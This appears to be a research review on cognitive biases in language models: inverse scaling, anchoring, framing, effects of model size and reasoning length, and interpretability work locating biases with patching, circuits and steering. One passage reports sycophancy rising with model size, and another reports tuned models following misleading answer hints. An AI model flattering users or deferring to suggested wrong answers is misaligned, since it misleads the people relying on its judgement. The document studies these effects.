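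That task tests a rule of logic called modus tollens. For example, if John has a pet, then John has a dog; John doesn't have a dog; therefore John doesn't have a pet. This argument is valid, but people often get the rule wrong. The smaller models in the contest called such arguments valid nearly 100% of the time, and the larger ones nearly 0%. But "Yes" was the right answer to all 1,236 questions. A small model that said "Yes" to everything would have scored 100% without using logic, and a larger one with a general preference for "No" would have scored 0% without copying a human error. The workers who checked the answers could look things up, and they agreed with 98.8% of them.

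Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, found that the trend reversed in larger models. They gave the same questions to four sizes of Google's PaLM, and accuracy was 100% at 1 billion parameters, 0% at 8 billion, 58% at 62 billion and 76% at 540 billion. Of the eleven winning tasks, six had this U shape in PaLM, one improved steadily with model size, and four still got worse. GPT-4 later scored almost perfectly on modus tollens. Comparing these PaLM models is fairer than comparing successive OpenAI models, although the smallest PaLM had trained on about a twentieth as much text as the others.

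A model that simply copied the error should have kept making it about as often as the text does, even as the model improved. Wei and colleagues suggest instead that medium-sized models can do only an easier task that resembles the real one, while large models can do the real one. The formula above shows the same pattern. But better imitation might also explain the improvement, because the largest models might have learned that logic exercises call for a logician's answer. For this reason, McKenzie and colleagues consider it hard to predict how imitated errors change as models grow.

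One worked example that included its reasoning removed almost all of the error at every size, with all four PaLM models scoring above 99%. The 8-billion-parameter model stayed at 0% when the same example left out the reasoning, so copying the example's answer does not explain its improvement. Even this model could apply the rule, and it had failed earlier because it answered without applying it.

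Another winning task shows how a prompt can produce an error that looks human. Models had to judge whether someone was right to take a bet, such as one with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. People often judge such decisions by how they turned out. PaLM's accuracy fell from 47% to 20% between the two smallest sizes, then rose to 88% at the largest. The prompt began with ten solved examples in which good bets had always won and bad bets had always lost. Medium-sized models may have learned from them to follow the outcome, which would look like a human bias that grows and then disappears as models get larger.

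### Preferences and beliefs

Bini and colleagues found that improving a model can have opposite effects on different kinds of questions. For each of four model families, they compared a large model with a smaller one of the same generation and with an older one, asking every model each of 16 questions 100 times. They counted an answer as human-like if it was irrational by their norm and matched what most people choose. The table shows the change in the share of human-like answers, in percentage points.

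| Comparison | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer against older | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Larger against smaller | −33 | +22 | +24 | −16 |

Every change except the 22-point rise was statistically significant. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions about beliefs, while its predecessor did so for two. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six questions about preferences, while Claude 2 did so for one.

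Six questions are a small basis for a claim about preferences in general, even with each asked 100 times. All four large models always preferred known odds to unknown ones, as most people do, but GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B never showed loss aversion. The comparison by size is also uncertain, because Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, although OpenAI has not published the size of either and GPT-4o scores slightly higher on MMLU.

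One explanation for the split is that questions about beliefs have answers that a model can check. Probability theory settles whether a coin is due to land heads, so training on mathematics and statistics should push a model toward the right answer. That training doesn't push a model toward either a sure gain or a gamble. Bini and colleagues suggest that human raters influence these choices by rewarding the ones they would make themselves, which would make the result an optimisation failure. Better imitation would also explain the result, since successive Qwen base models became better at predicting people. The comparison didn't include base models, so the data can't distinguish the two explanations.

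A model could also look rational about beliefs and human-like about preferences by reciting published research from memory. The questions came from that research, which gives the correct answers to probability puzzles but, for choices between two gambles, reports only what most people chose.

Bini and colleagues' forecasting experiment avoids this problem because they generated the data themselves. Each value in a series was a fraction ρ of the previous one plus random noise. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 10, but people forecast as if ρ were higher. The three smaller models that could read charts did the same, while the three larger ones were close to the truth. This supports a real gain in competence, though a limited one, because the larger models made the human error when they forecast five steps ahead.

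The matching experiment on preferences is less convincing. Models saw 1,000 charts of share prices and decided how much to invest. People invest more when a chart's eye-catching days were good ones. Larger models responded more positively than smaller ones, but the smaller models' responses were negative or near zero. With the estimated effect of size added, the larger GPT and Gemini models' responses are still about zero or slightly below, so "more human-like" here mostly means less opposed to the human pattern. Only the larger Claude model's response was positive.

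A model's bias may depend less on whether a question has a correct answer than on whether a rule leads to that answer. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports that models mostly beat people on a card problem like the one with A, K, 4 and 7, but misjudged how common certain words are in ways that resemble a human bias. Questions about word frequency also have correct answers, but a model can't derive them from the question. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports that adding an emotional story did not change the decisions of two reasoning models in any of nine scenarios, all of which had a rule that determined the right outcome.

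Size can make a bias worse when there is no such rule. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested how well Qwen3.5 models judge research proposals. From 2 to 35 billion parameters, the share of sound proposals they recognised rose from 72% to 93%, but the share of weak ones they recognised fell from 31% to 19%. If they called the rest sound, their approval rate for weak proposals rose from 69% to 81%, and the gap between their approval rates for sound and weak proposals grew from 3 to 12 points. The larger model was therefore more lenient but also better at telling the two apart. *How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases* (2025) found that, in models that also process images, sycophancy mostly rose with size while deference to authority mostly fell.

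### Longer reasoning

Changing how long a model reasons doesn't change its weights, which avoids most of the problems with comparing model generations. Kraishan varied reasoning length on the 30 vignettes that produced the scores of +0.163 for anchoring and −0.336 for framing. The experiment paired reasoning models from four families with versions that did not reason, and limited reasoning to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. Collecting ten answers to each prompt in each condition took 12,350 calls.

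The limits did not control how long most of the models actually reasoned. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens.

| Limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Kraishan therefore related bias to the tokens each model used, not to the limit. No model became reliably less biased as it reasoned for longer. Reasoning models' average absolute bias score was 0.031 higher than that of their comparison models (95% interval −0.010 to +0.074). The interval makes a large average benefit from reasoning unlikely, since the scores without reasoning were between 0.24 and 0.29 in three of the four families. But it covers all six biases together, and the study provides little evidence about reasoning that runs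 to many thousands of tokens.

Anchoring was as strong with the longest reasoning as with none, so these models do not seem to use their reasoning to adjust away from the anchor step by step, as people do in Lieder and colleagues' account. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five vignettes, but only by 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the effect.

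### What a reversed bias implies

Of the six biases, only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans. Escalation of commitment means persisting with a failing plan because of what one has already put into it. Confirmation bias means favouring evidence that fits one's beliefs, and availability means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The p-values below are corrected for testing six biases.

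| Bias | Mean score | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | 0.037 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | 0.010 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | 0.197 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | 0.227 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | 0.256 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | 0.256 |

A model that only copied human text could not have a negative score where the text has a positive one. If the text has a framing effect of +0.30, a score of −0.336 requires prediction errors and post-training to contribute a combined −0.636. The imitated bias may still be there, outweighed by a larger effect in the other direction. Kraishan suggests that preference training weakened the human biases so far that they reversed, but did not test base models, which would show whether the scores were positive before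 post-training.

The loss aversion result has a different problem, which is that the models' score of −0.586 may reflect correct payoff calculations instead of a reversed bias. Kraishan notes that someone who simply maximised expected payoff would also score negative on these choices. If the two versions of each question differed only in something irrelevant, that person should score zero. So if Kraishan is right, the versions differ in something that matters, and zero is not the neutral score. The framing result does not depend on payoffs in this way.

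Five vignettes per bias also make firm conclusions difficult. If a bias had no real direction, all five would still point the same way by chance 6.25% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁵), so even complete agreement would not pass the usual 5% threshold in a test that counts only directions. The framing effect is significant because it is large, whereas the size of the loss aversion effect varied too much across its five vignettes to be significant.

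All seven models leaned the same way on four of the biases. Kraishan considers this agreement informative, but it could come from the vignettes, since all the models were given the same ones. If a vignette describes a loss in a way that makes caution sensible, every competent model will respond cautiously, and their agreement is evidence about the vignette.

### Studies in which reasoning helped

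Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, found less anchoring in reasoning models. They wrote 100 new questions with numerical answers. For 60 of them, the model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than an anchor, and the researchers calculated

anchor index = |median after high anchor − median after low anchor|/|high anchor − low anchor|

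An index of 1 means the answers moved as far apart as the anchors. For people, the index is usually between 0.4 and 0.6. The other 40 questions came after an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine result.

| Model | Questions with clear anchoring | Anchor index |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 60.5% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.0% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 27.3% | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 25.0% | 0.28 |
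| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 22.0% | 0.32 |

An imitated bias should approach the human level as models improve, but the index here starts within the human range and falls below it. This decline favours incomplete learning, though better knowledge could also explain it, since a model that knows the answer has less reason to use the anchor as a clue. Most of the decline occurred without reasoning. GPT-4o's index was only 2 to 5 points above those of the two reasoning models, which also differed from it in size and training.

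Huang and colleagues also added a reasoning step without changing the weights, by having two smaller models set out a standard for judging each question before answering it. Clear anchoring fell from 34.7% to 24.7% of questions in Llama 3.1 8B, but stayed at about 40% in Qwen2.5 7B. These results are closer to Kraishan's than one would expect from the comparison between different models.

*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) reports that two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, resisted framing bias better than other models of similar size, but showed no comparable gain on other biases. Kraishan points out that the framing result is compatible with a reversed framing effect. If a test counts only shifts in the human direction as biased, a model that shifts the opposite way looks resistant, however strongly the wording affects it.

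## Locating and altering a bias inside the network

Changing a model's size or how long it reasons alters much of its computation at once. Researchers who have a copy of the weights can instead record what each part of the network computes, replace only some of it, and see whether the bias changes. Such experiments can identify which parts carry an anchor's influence to the answer, but showing where the bias came from takes further evidence.

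### Patching, circuits and steering

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information a token already has. The outputs of these components are called activations and, unlike the weights, change with every prompt.

Activation patching tests whether a component carries an effect. Researchers run a model on an anchored prompt and on a matching prompt without the anchor. They then run the anchored prompt again, but replace one component's activations with those from the other prompt. If the answer moves back toward the unanchored one, the component was carrying some of the anchor's influence. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the component directly. But if the answer doesn't change, the component may still be involved. If two attention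 heads can each carry the whole effect, replacing one of them may make no difference.

Patching every component separately takes a great many runs, so researchers often estimate the results with attribution patching. Let m be some measure of the answer, a the component's activation on the anchored prompt, and a′ its activation on the other prompt. Then

change in m ≈ (a′ − a) × slope of m at a

One calculation gives the slopes for all components. The estimate is exact only if the slope stays constant between a and a′. Suppose a = 0 and a′ = 2, and m rises by 1 as the activation goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. Real patching would raise m by 1, but the slope at 0 is 1, so multiplying it by the change in activation gives an estimate of 2. Integrated gradients, a refinement that averages the slope over the whole path, uses a slope of 0.5 and gives the correct answer of 1. *When Attribution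 Patching Lies* (2026) proposes another correction for errors in attribution patching. Because the estimates can be wrong, a high attribution score is a reason to test a component but doesn't prove that it matters.

A circuit is a part of the network that reproduces a behaviour when researchers replace the activations everywhere else. It can consist of whole components or of edges, the pathways from one component to another.

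Steering changes a model's activations directly. Researchers usually compute a steering vector, which is the average difference between the model's activations on two sets of prompts, and add or subtract it while the model answers. If this reduces a bias, activations in that direction can influence the bias, but the bias may normally arise another way. Pushing activations far enough in any direction disrupts a model, so researchers also need to try random directions for comparison.

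### The pathways that carry an anchor

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, looked for the circuits behind anchoring in base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each of their 100 numerical questions had nine answer options, including the correct answer, a low anchor and a high anchor (27, 15 and 49 days for one question). The anchored prompts began with an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine that had stopped on one of the anchors. The control prompts replaced that number with a string of X's of the same token length, so the other tokens kept their positions.

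Their measure was

m = logit(correct) − logit(anchor)

A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds. If m = 2, the correct option is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the anchor option. The anchor's effect is

Δm = m_anchored − m_control

A negative Δm means the anchor option has gained relative to the correct one. The table also shows how far the average answer moved, as a percentage of the distance between the smallest and largest options.

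| Model | Δm, low anchor | Δm, high anchor | Answer shift, low anchor | Answer shift, high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (base) | −1.28 | −2.29 | −11.2% | +13.4% |
| Qwen (tuned) | −3.69 | −7.10 | −14.1% | +20.2% |
| Llama (base) | −0.12 | −0.31 | −3.5% | +4.2% |
| Llama (tuned) | −0.78 | −1.41 | −6.3% | +2.3% |

All four models showed anchoring. Judging by Δm, tuning made it about three times as strong in Qwen and at least four times as strong in Llama. The answers shifted much less than would be expected from Δm, and tuned Llama's answers moved less toward high anchors than base Llama's. Sharpening may explain this mismatch, because it enlarges every gap between logits. Across questions with high anchors, Δm was also only weakly correlated with how far tuned Llama's answers moved (rank correlation 0.18, compared with 0.75 for base Llama). The circuit for high anchors in tuned Llama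 may therefore have little to do with anchored answers.

To test a circuit, Owusu and colleagues ran the control prompt, kept the circuit's activations, and replaced all the others with activations from the anchored prompt. They then calculated how much of the anchor's effect the circuit had undone:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_anchored)/(m_control − m_anchored)

Suppose m is 2.0 on the control prompt and 0.5 on the anchored one, so Δm is −1.5. If keeping 5% of the edges at their control values gives m = 1.7, the faithfulness is (1.7 − 0.5)/(2.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. A circuit that has no effect scores 0, and one that overshoots the control value scores above 1.

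Circuits made of edges recovered the effect better than those made of whole components. Averaged over circuit sizes, the best method scored 0.92 to 0.97 with edges and 0.60 to 0.71 with components. Owusu and colleagues find this unsurprising, because edges divide the network more finely and have done better on other tasks too. A component may send its output to many others, only a few of which matter for anchoring. The result counts against the idea that a few "biased" components cause anchoring, but it doesn't distinguish anchoring from other behaviour.

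**Which circuits transfer**

The models seem to process low and high anchors through much the same pathways. In each model, the top 5% of edges for low anchors and the top 5% for high anchors shared 66 to 71% of their edges, whereas two random sets of that size would share about 5%. Base and tuned versions of the same model shared almost as many, 64 to 66%.

Sharing edges does not guarantee that a circuit found in one case works in another. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits containing 5% of the edges. Random edge sets of the same size scored about zero.

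| Tested on | Its own circuit | Circuit for the opposite anchor | Circuit from the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (base), low anchor | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Qwen (tuned), low anchor | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Llama (base), low anchor | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama (tuned), low anchor | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Qwen (base), high anchor | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Qwen (tuned), high anchor | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
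| Llama (base), high anchor | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama (tuned), high anchor | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Circuits transferred well between the base and tuned versions for most high anchors, but poorly for three of the four low ones. Owusu and colleagues conclude that tuning keeps the broad structure but changes which edges matter most. However, errors in ranking the edges may explain some of the failures. On low-anchor prompts, tuned Llama's own circuit scored 0.41, while the circuit for high anchors scored 0.81. If the rankings were precise, a model's own circuit should do at least as well as a borrowed one.

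Averaging over all circuit sizes obscures these differences, because large circuits dominate the average. Tuned Llama's circuit for low anchors averaged 0.92 despite scoring only 0.41 with 5% of the edges. Random sets averaged about 0.25, as would a set that recovered nothing until it contained half the network.

As with the Gandhi question, the anchor was always one of the options, so the circuit may just be repeating a recent number. Leaving the anchor off the list would help test this. If a slot machine that stopped on 49 still made the model more likely to choose 45, the model would be doing more than copying.

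### Earlier work on anchoring

Owusu and colleagues found the important edges mostly in the earlier layers of Llama and in the middle and later layers of Qwen. Huang and colleagues, who created the *SynAnchors* questions to compare anchoring in models of different sizes, had already concluded that anchoring is shallow, meaning it happens in the early layers. Their evidence came from ten questions on which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had shown anchoring.

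The researchers added random noise to the model's representations of certain words, including the anchor, "higher", "lower" and the subject of the question. They then restored the original activations one position and layer at a time and measured how far the answer probabilities moved back. Restoring the anchor-related words helped only before the middle layers, and usually less than restoring the subject of the question. The model's own first answer, "higher" or "lower", had little effect.

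These results show where in the network the anchor's position in the prompt matters, but not necessarily where anchoring happens. Once attention has copied information about the anchor to later tokens, restoring the anchor's position can have little effect, even if the copied information still influences the answer. After the last attention step, no earlier position can affect the answer, so some fading is inevitable for every word in the prompt. Noise also makes the words unreadable rather than neutral, so the experiment mixes the effect of the anchor with the effect of understanding the question. Owusu and colleagues avoided this problem by using X's.

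In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) attributed anchoring to parts of the prompt instead of parts of the network. Valencia-Clavijo tested six older base models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, and divided each prompt into a scene, a comparison, a question and the anchor. To measure the anchor's contribution to an answer, Valencia-Clavijo added the anchor to each of the eight combinations of the other three parts and averaged the change in the answer's log-probability. This average is the anchor's Banzhaf value, a measure from voting theory.

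Changing the anchor from 10 to 65 generally raised the models' estimates, by a median of about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 for people in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment. But in GPT-Neo 125M, the higher anchor often raised the estimate while lowering the anchor's measured contribution.

The contribution is an average over all 101 possible answers from 0% to 100%, so it can be zero even when an anchor shifts the estimate. Suppose an anchor raises the log-probability of the higher half of the answers by 1 and lowers that of the lower half by 1. The estimate rises sharply, but the average contribution is zero. Valencia-Clavijo does not claim to have identified an internal mechanism, and the method could not identify one, because it changes only the prompt.

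### Reading and steering biases in CogBias

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to detect and remove biases in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They grouped the biases into four families: judgement, information processing, social beliefs, and response habits such as picking the first option.

To detect a bias, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations which of two kinds of prompt it has just processed. In their first attempt, only one kind contained an instruction to think carefully. The probes were over 99% accurate even at the first layer, where the model has done almost no processing. The researchers recognised that the probes were detecting the instruction rather than a bias.

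Huang and colleagues then gave both kinds of prompt guidance about the same mental shortcut, with one version describing it as generally reliable and the other warning that it was not. The probes were still 97.8% accurate on average, which they take as evidence that models represent biases internally. But a model that understood the guidance and ignored it would also have different activations for the two versions. To show that a probe detects bias, researchers would need to keep the guidance the same and check whether the probe predicts which answers are biased.

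For steering, they changed a model's activations h to

h′ = h − αv

where v is the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, scaled to a length of 1, and α sets the strength. At the best settings, the share of biased answers fell by 26 to 32%.

A control experiment makes this hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues repeated the steering at α = 1.5 with 100 random directions. Averaged over both models and all four families, the learned directions lowered the bias score by 0.120 and the random ones by 0.113. None of the eight comparisons was statistically significant, and in three of them the random directions did better. Directions learned from one family of biases also worked about as well on the others. The researchers acknowledge that disturbing the activations in any direction may be enough to lower the score, though they consider the learned directions slightly better. The experiment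 is therefore weak evidence that v represents a bias.

**The cost to other abilities**

Huang and colleagues report that steering at α = 0.1 left Llama's performance on 25 benchmarks almost unchanged, but the bias score fell by only 0.05 to 0.09 at that strength. The larger reductions in Llama required an α of 1.6 to 3.0, which the benchmark results don't cover.

In Qwen, stronger steering came with larger losses in benchmark performance. Steering against judgement biases at α = 2.2 lowered its average benchmark score by 19.0 percentage points, including a fall of 50.5 points on medical exam questions. Steering against information-processing biases at α = 1.8 lowered the average by 10.8 points. For the other two bias families, α was 0.1 and the average loss was about a point or less. A strongly steered model may also score as less biased partly because it no longer gives usable answers.

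More precise interventions can remove useful behaviour too. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied hints such as "I think the answer is B" in multiple-choice questions. In Gemma 2 2B, they reduced attention to the hint to a tenth of its usual level. This removed 75% of the additional wrong answers caused by misleading hints, but also 76% of the accuracy gained from correct ones.

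### From location to origin

An anchor can only affect the answer through some pathway in the network, whether the model copied anchoring from people or overapplied a rule about nearby numbers. Mapping that pathway therefore cannot distinguish imitation from incomplete learning. It also cannot rule out an effect of the architecture, like the position bias in untrained transformers.

Changing how the model represents the speaker would be a more relevant test of imitation. Researchers could shift the activations linked to the Assistant persona and see whether anchoring changes, as it should if the model copied the habit from certain kinds of people. None of the three anchoring studies included this test.

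If a base model and its tuned version share a mechanism, that mechanism probably arose before post-training. Yahia and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of such sharing, though for social stereotypes rather than cognitive biases. They added noise to the word for a social group, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence, and then restored the original activations. In three model families, activations from the base model restored the preference in the tuned model about as well as the tuned model's own did, and the reverse was also true.

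Some of this compatibility is expected, because a tuned model starts as a copy of its base and often changes little. Even a clear result would show only that the mechanism existed before post-training, and it could still have come from either imitation or incomplete learning.

A mechanism that differs between the two versions is harder to interpret, because post-training may have created a new pathway or changed when the model uses an old one. The poor transfer of some anchoring circuits is compatible with either explanation.

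Gupta and colleagues found good evidence that tuning can activate an existing mechanism. In three tuned models, resetting eight attention heads to the activations they had without the hint reversed 69 to 92% of the answers that hints had changed. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. They then copied some of the base model's weights for these heads into a tuned model, including weights that help determine what a head attends to. The tuned model still followed hints about as often, so those weights did not account for the difference between the base and tuned models.

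After training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading hint, the Llama 3.1 8B base model followed such hints in chat format at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting the same eight heads reversed 54 to 73% of the changed answers. The examples could not have taught the model to follow hints by demonstration, so they must have brought out something it could already do.

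Prompt format also matters. In plain text, most of the base models followed hints, and tuning reduced this tendency in four of six families. In chat format, most of the base models rarely answered correctly even without a hint, so there were few correct answers for a hint to change. This may explain much of the very large gap between base and tuned models in the earlier study by some of the same researchers.

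### Combining training checkpoints with patching

Following a bias and its circuit through the checkpoints saved during training, and swapping activations between neighbouring checkpoints, would be more informative than comparing the base model with the finished one. If a bias grows during one stage, and swapping a particular part of the computation reverses most of that growth, that part accounts for most of the change.

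Gupta and colleagues did this for hints in Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They compared the checkpoint after DPO with the one after the final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. In tests on five models, the later checkpoint responded more strongly to hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. The exception was Tulu 3 70B, whose weights had hardly changed.

They then ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, in six middle layers. They measured the result as

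M = (effect after the swap − original effect)/(other checkpoint's effect − original effect)

Suppose hints raise the probability of the suggested answer by 20 points in one checkpoint and 30 in the other. If giving the first checkpoint the second's patterns changes its increase from 20 points to 27, the swap closes 7 of the 10 points between them, so M = 0.7. The actual values were between 0.61 and 0.73, whichever checkpoint received the other's patterns.

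In Tulu, some random control sets of six layers moved the effect just as far, so the experiment failed a standard that the researchers had set in advance. They later noticed that those sets all contained a layer with an important head from the circuit. When they excluded that layer, the absolute value of M was below 0.3 for all 20 random sets in each model. This supports their explanation, but they made the exclusion after seeing the first results.

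This final stage gives the model no human answers to copy, so the additional response to misleading hints is an optimisation failure. The ability it builds on may still have come from imitation.

The same approach could work for anchoring with OLMo's public checkpoints. Researchers would first measure anchoring in every checkpoint with the same plain-text prompts, leaving the anchor off the list of options. Where the bias changes from one checkpoint to the next, they would swap activations between the two. This would identify the training stage and the parts of the network involved, but not what in the training caused the change. To find the cause, they would have to repeat that stage with different data, for example without passages in which people's estimates follow an arbitrary number, and see whether the same pathway still forms.

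Researchers have carried out parts of this programme for other behaviours. Gupta and colleagues studied hints by exchanging attention patterns between successive stages, and Yahia and colleagues studied stereotypes by exchanging activations between base and tuned models. Neither group tested numerical anchors. Owusu and colleagues did, but they compared only base models with finished ones, and they transferred a list of important edges between them rather than activations.
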